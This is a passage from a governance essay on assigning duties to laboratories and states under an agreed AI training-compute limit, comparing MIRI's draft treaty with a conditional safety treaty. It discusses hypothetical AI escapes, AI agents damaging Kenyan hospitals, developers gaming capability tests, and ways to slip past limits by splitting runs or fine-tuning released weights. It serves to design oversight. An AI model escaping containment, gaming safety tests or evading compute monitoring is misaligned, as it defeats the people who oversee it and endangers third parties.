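The SIPRI paper's diagnosis is stronger than its remedy. It concludes that self-governance will not be enough and that only governments, acting together, can ensure minimum standards. Yet none of its three recommendations to states would have a government compel or forbid anything. It does, though, choose steps that need no international agreement so that work can begin at once.

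Boulanin and colleagues also observe that "the state" is not one actor, a point that theories of responsibility tend to miss. Economy ministries usually promote the responsible development of AI, while cybersecurity agencies or the ministries of the interior, justice, foreign affairs or defence handle misuse. These bodies compete, duplicate work and fail to share information. A duty addressed only to "the state" can therefore end up with no office responsible for it.

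### Do companies and states owe anything to the same people?

Deriving the duties of companies and governments from one rule may seem artificial, because a company's directors answer to its owners and a government answers to its voters. Miller takes this worry seriously. He thinks citizens could reasonably refuse to make an unlimited commitment in advance to rescuing foreigners, because soldiers would face the danger and taxpayers would pay for it.

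But he is writing about rescue, and restraint mostly means not endangering strangers. Wenar points out that we make people with guns responsible for not shooting anyone, rather than asking everyone else to wear body armour. That duty extends beyond the gun owner's family and business partners. Goodin's account of vulnerability supports the same conclusion. As *The Vulnerability Principle* summarises it, agents acquire special responsibilities towards people who are specially vulnerable to their choices. Patients in Kenya whose hospital depends on a laboratory's containment would be vulnerable in this way wherever the laboratory's owners live. The objection still applies to a duty to rescue foreigners from somebody else's system.

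### Does agreement on the aim settle the tasks?

A single starting point does not produce duties for both companies and states, and the philosophers who have tried hardest to supply a rule for assigning tasks do not claim that it does. Miller lists several norms for deciding which state should protect people in danger, including nearness, historical ties and special capacity, and admits that they conflict. In his broader theory, which Dzah summarises, six considerations count equally: who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who is responsible for the outcome, who benefits, who is able to help and who belongs to the same community as the victims.

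Most of the six point to the laboratory when an AI system escapes during a test. They help much less in choosing between the state where the company is based, which may have gained more from the company's success, and the state where the data centre stands, which can cut the power.

The best reply is that a framework can be useful without there being only one correct way to divide the duties. Driving on either side of the road works if everyone knows which side to use. Similarly, governments could decide that the state with the data centre acts first and the company's home state second, though the reverse order might work almost as well. The common rule still lets them reject any assignment that leaves somebody free to let a system copy itself.

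### Would states accept companies as equals?

Companies and states can have different duties that come from the same source. Governments make law, so a treaty that listed companies beside them might seem to give a business the same rank as a country. The failure of the 2003 norms shows how strong this objection can be. Governments accepted the Guiding Principles eight years later, when the text left lawmaking to them and gave companies different responsibilities. Under the copying rule, a laboratory would have no more standing to negotiate a treaty than a chemical manufacturer has under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

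States may be more reluctant to accept the rule for their own military systems, where the objection is more about secrecy than about companies. A government might also order a laboratory to break the rule. Goodin argues that we have no general duty to help others do their duty, but that we do have a duty to let them do it, which we owe mainly to the people their duty protects. On this view, the order would wrong the potential victims more than the laboratory. That makes it easier to forbid such orders without treating the company as the government's equal.

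### Can sharing a duty dilute the blame?

The more actors share a duty, the easier it is for each to blame the rest. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of it. In a responsibility void, several people together produce a result for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the result. After an AI escape, the laboratory might be responsible for the faulty containment and the regulator for a late inspection, with nobody responsible for the harm to the hospital.

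Thompson has a good reply to the most common excuse, "If I don't do it, someone else will." If this excused one laboratory, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for something they had all been willing to do. A second failure doesn't cancel the first either, so the man on Wenar's bench is no less to blame because another passer-by also walked on.

These replies show that blame need not shrink when several actors share a duty, but they do not show that anyone will assign it. The commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks deliberately named no individuals, and one of its chairmen later explained that naming them would have broken up the commission. An international inquiry into an AI escape, with American and Chinese members, would face at least as much pressure to describe the failure without naming a culprit.

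Thompson proposes appointing people, before anything goes wrong, to watch how an organisation works and correct its weaknesses. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to a disaster. They need to be both independent and knowledgeable, and he admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends in it. METR has already run into this difficulty in its work at Anthropic. For the copying rule, each government could name one official who answers for the containment standards, and each laboratory one executive who answers for meeting them. This would involve still more people, as Thompson concedes of his own proposal, but neither the official nor the executive could later deny that the job was theirs.

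## How could the duties be assigned for one agreed limit?

According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman called on 30 November 2026 for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. An agreed limit creates at least eight tasks. Somebody has to set the limit, measure how close each model is to it, give notice of large training runs, stop training in time, inspect, punish breaches, compensate victims and decide when training may resume.

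Suppose governments agree that no developer may use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model until its monitors have caught every escape attempt in a 60-day test open to outside attackers. The 10²⁷ figure is only an illustration. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and four of them name a level above which training would be illegal. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. A laboratory can calculate how much computing it will use before it starts training, but not how capable the model will be.

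The test is open to outsiders because closed tests can miss weaknesses. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an experiment in which well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected AI system. None made it produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When the public was allowed to try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

### A first allocation

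In the table below, the host state is the country where the data centre stands, and the home state is the country where the company has its headquarters. A Council, made up of the United States, China and any other country that hosts a frontier laboratory, oversees an international inspectorate. A separate tribunal can examine secret evidence. All frontier laboratories pay into a shared fund for victims.

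The supervisor checks that the first duty-holder has done the job and orders a correction if it has not. If no correction follows by a fixed deadline, the back-up has to act.

| Task | First duty | Supervisor | Back-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Council, because its members can bind the laboratories by law | All member states at a yearly meeting, because an escape could harm any of them | Head of the inspectorate, who can act within days |
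| Measure | Laboratory, because it has the training records | Host regulator, because it can demand those records | Inspectorate, because it has no national company to protect |
| Notify | Laboratory, because it knows its plans first | Host regulator, because it can fine a company for silence | Data-centre operator, because its own records show large runs |
| Stop | Laboratory, because it can halt a run in minutes | Host regulator, because it can have the power cut off | Home state, because it can give orders to the directors |
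| Inspect | Host regulator, because it has legal powers of entry | Inspectorate, because it can compare countries | Home state, because it can search the head office |
| Penalise | Host state's courts, because they can fine and imprison | Inspectorate, because it can report unpunished breaches | Home state, because it can reach the company's assets |
| Compensate | Laboratory, because it created the risk | Host regulator, because it can forbid uninsured runs | Shared fund, because a disaster could bankrupt the laboratory |
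| Decide to resume | Inspectorate, because it has run the safety test and sells no models | Council, because governments will want a chance to object | Tribunal, because it can rule if the others miss the deadline |

Older treaties offer little guidance on the decision to resume. Finke examined eight sets of weapons and environmental agreements and found that none specified when it would have achieved its purpose and would end. Most only have rules for states that want to leave. Finke suggests a five-year limit on computing, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. Governments would need to approve those conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

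The example fixes the safety condition at the start, so the inspectorate only has to judge whether a laboratory has met it. This is quicker, but it assumes that governments can write a good condition before they have seen how the limit works. Companies would also work hard to pass the test, whether or not that made their models safer. It would be sensible to begin with the 60-day test and let the inspectorate propose a better one later.

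### A draft that leaves almost everything to states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley believes that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Its draft treaty would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The full text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

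The draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more compute than the main limit, and the draft would let people keep using them.

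An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under the Council, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Each member state would have to keep every company on its territory below the limits. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, it would have to report the plan to the Technical Body and give that body's staff access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (widely used AI chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. States would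 also have to outlaw research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and set up an agency to punish those who did it.

Under this draft, companies would have hardly any duties of their own. They could keep their chips and run existing models, but data-centre operators might have to declare how their chips were being used. States would impose all other duties on companies through national law, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

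### A draft that makes companies prove their case

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would allow development above a computing threshold if the model passed certain audits. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, for which the proposal gives no number. They would also test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it makes no exception for an international research project.

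Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer used. Developers might also have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. Developers would therefore have much more to do than under the MIRI draft, and would have to persuade the institutes before they could continue.

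| Task | First duty in the worked example | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Council | The treaty, then the Technical Body, subject to veto | Safety institutes |
| Measure | Laboratory | State, with checks by the Technical Body | Cloud companies for computing, safety institutes for risk |
| Notify | Laboratory | State | Cloud companies |
| Stop | Laboratory | State; the Technical Body can order a pause | State |
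| Inspect | Host regulator | Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Safety institutes and private auditors, perhaps an international body |
| Penalise | Host state's courts | State for companies; Council or other members for states | State, with no penalties specified |
| Compensate | Laboratory | Nobody | Nobody |
| Decide to resume | Inspectorate | Council | Safety institutes |

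The MIRI draft duplicates the approval of training runs by design, which seems wise because two rival governments are unlikely to leave the checking to each other. The conditional treaty is vaguer about shared tasks. It doesn't explain what happens if the institutes disagree about the threshold. China also had no official national institute in 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

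Neither draft gives victims a right to compensation. Human extinction, MIRI's main concern, would leave nobody to compensate, but a smaller escape could still ruin a hospital.

### A laboratory miscounts

An American laboratory gives notice of a training run in Texas that will use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has counted pretraining but left out reinforcement learning, which adds 3 × 10²⁶, so the true total is 1.2 × 10²⁷. The mistake could be honest. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a computing threshold should include training after pretraining.

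The laboratory must act first, by correcting its notice and stopping at the limit. If it does not, the American regulator should spot the discrepancy in the data centre's records and order the laboratory to stop. The excess training would take about 23 days on 100,000 H100 chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, so an alert regulator would have time to act. If the regulator misses the error, the inspectorate must measure the run itself.

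The inspectorate cannot stop the run, however. The back-up for that task is the company's home state, which here is again the United States. The first allocation therefore has a gap whenever a company trains in its own country.

A mistake about capability would be harder to catch than one about computing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic risk report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests of its models' research ability. A regulator would need access to those tests as well as the chip records.

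### A government runs a secret project

If a defence ministry in a Council country trains a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a military data centre, the ministry is the developer and must measure, give notice and stop. It will do none of these if it wants to keep the project secret. The national regulator works for the same government, the army runs the data centre, and the home and host states are the same, so the inspectorate is the only independent check, and it must first find the project.

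Recruitment might provide a clue that a government is running a secret AI project. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government could find it hard to recruit the best of them unnoticed. But he also expects some states to refuse inspectors access to military data centres.

The MIRI draft is surprisingly weak on inspections. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The other country could then invoke Article XII, which permits "protective actions" against a project if there is credible evidence of a breach. These include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, though only as a last resort and normally after measures such as sanctions. A veto could therefore bring two nuclear powers closer to an attack based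 on evidence that inspectors had not been able to check.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule on paper, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The conditional treaty would require a government's own safety institute to audit its defence ministry, so the check would hardly be independent. The worked example also has a gap, because its table gives nobody the duty to penalise a state.

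### A company moves its training abroad

If a Canadian laboratory moves a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to Malaysia, the allocation works as long as Malaysia has joined the agreement. The laboratory must stop at the limit. If it doesn't, the Malaysian regulator must order it to stop, and if Malaysia fails to do so, Canada must step in. The inspectorate would have to tell Canada that Malaysia had missed its deadline.

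If Malaysia has not joined, it has no duty under the agreement, and Canada should be the supervisor rather than the back-up. The MIRI draft covers part of this problem. Its rules on banned research make each state responsible for its share of cross-border work, for example when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The draft would also normally bar sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If the company moved its headquarters and staff as well, control over chips would be almost the only restraint left.

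The laboratory could also split the run between data centres in four member countries, with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in each. Each regulator would see a run well below the limit, and nobody would be responsible for adding the four together. Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways a developer could make a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters.

### Someone else pushes a released model past the limit

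A laboratory lawfully publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A start-up downloads them and plans to train the model further with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁷. The start-up is now the developer and must stop halfway through the extra training, when the total reaches the limit of 10²⁷. If it continues, the data-centre operator is unlikely to report it, because the operator sees a customer using a fifth of the permitted computing and does not know which model the customer started from.

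MIRI's separate limit for existing models would catch the start-up, but not everyone. The owner of sixteen H100 chips could reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days without having to declare the chips. The amount of computing used is also a poor guide to the danger of changing a finished model, since removing its safeguards takes very little computing.

It is more practical to act before publication. A laboratory could test what a competent outsider might turn the model into with some extra training, and keep the weights private if the result would be dangerous. Barnett similarly counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to become so. He thinks it may be effectively impossible to stop people using such a model once it is public and can run on a small cluster. No allocation of duties solves this problem for models already in circulation.

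### A model harms a country outside the agreement

Suppose agents from an American laboratory disable hospitals in Kenya, which has not joined the agreement, and do $3 billion of damage. The laboratory must shut the agents down and pay. If it does not act, the American regulator must order the shutdown and call on the insurance. If the insurance and the laboratory's assets cover only $1 billion, the shared fund should pay the other $2 billion.

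But the first allocation gives countries outside the agreement no right to money from the fund. It also doesn't require anyone to warn Kenya, because the duty to notify covers only planned training runs.

Member states may object to paying for countries that have accepted none of the duties. That objection would be strong if a country had sheltered illegal training runs, and the fund could exclude such a country. The objection is weak in the case of Kenya, which hosts no frontier laboratory and did nothing to cause the escape.

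### The revised allocation

| Task | First duty | Supervisor | Back-up | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Whoever trains the model last, counting all earlier training | Host regulator | Inspectorate | Further training of released models |
| Notify | Laboratory, in one notice covering every site | Inspectorate, which adds the sites together | Data-centre operators | Runs split between countries |
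| Stop | Laboratory | Host regulator, or the home regulator if the host is outside the agreement | Other Council members, by withholding chips | Companies that train at home or outside the agreement |
| Test before publishing weights | Laboratory | Host regulator, which can forbid publication | Inspectorate | Dangerous changes by outsiders |
| Warn of an escape | Laboratory | Host state, which passes the warning to every country at risk | Inspectorate | Victims outside the agreement |
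| Inspect a government site | Inspectorate | Tribunal, which can end an abusive inspection | Other members' intelligence services | Secret state projects |
| Penalise a state | Other Council members | Tribunal, which must first find a breach | All member states | Secret state projects |
| Compensate | Laboratory, wherever the victims live | Host regulator | Shared fund, on the same terms | Victims outside the agreement |

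The Council still sets the limit, and the inspectorate still decides on resumption. The rules for inspecting and penalising companies change only in who acts as back-up. If a company trains in its own country, the other Council members act as back-up instead of the home state.

The rows on governments remain the weakest. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, so if the United States broke the agreement, the other members could impose sanctions but could not switch those chips off. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger arrangement in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, but leave it out of their draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on mechanisms, including enforcement built into chips, that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

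A government that expects an inspection may also leave the agreement. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Neither great power seems likely to accept this. Finke proposes four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining members could react if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. A short notice period makes joining easier but gives the other members less time to respond when one leaves to race ahead.

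### Will any fixed limit soon be out of date?

As training methods improve, the computing that a given capability requires falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. The highest figure comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group that wrote the draft treaty, and refers to "catch-up" progress, in which later developers match an earlier result with less computing. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer can match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today with

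10²⁷ / rᵗ

| Years from now | FLOP needed if r = 3 | FLOP needed if r = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

At the faster rate, after two years, 16 H100 chips could train such a model in about seven months. At the slower rate, it would be about seven years before a cluster of that size could train one within a year. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or whether either would last, but a fixed limit would fail at either rate.

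The limit could be lowered regularly, but much would then depend on what happens when governments cannot agree. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency reduction ends after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either can restore the old limit by withholding approval. It would be safer for the limit to fall by a factor of three each year unless the Council voted to keep it. Even this would be too slow if methods improved 60-fold in a year. A run at the lowered limit would then produce a model that takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train with today's methods, 20 times the original limit. Eventually the limit would also fall so low that it applied to clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

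Governments could instead slow the research that makes the limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, few enough for inspectors to interview. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind. But he warns that they would be far less effective once AI could do the research, because inspectors would have fewer people to interview and more copies of a model to watch.

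A limit on capability would not need recalculating every time training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Finke adds that a determined developer could game any definition of capability levels. These are good reasons not to rely on capability tests alone, but the tests could supplement a computing limit. The planned amount of computing would determine who had to give notice, and tests at intervals during the run would determine whether the laboratory had to stop early. The host regulator could then halt the training of an unexpectedly capable model at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the laboratory had kept within the computing limit.

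A limit that works for only a year or two could still give safety researchers more time. Barnett argues for acting early because there may be no clear warning before restraint becomes impossible. That is a reason to accept an imperfect limit now, but not to leave it unchanged. Even at the slower rate, by the end of Finke's five-year term a fixed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow models that would take 243 times that much computing to train today.
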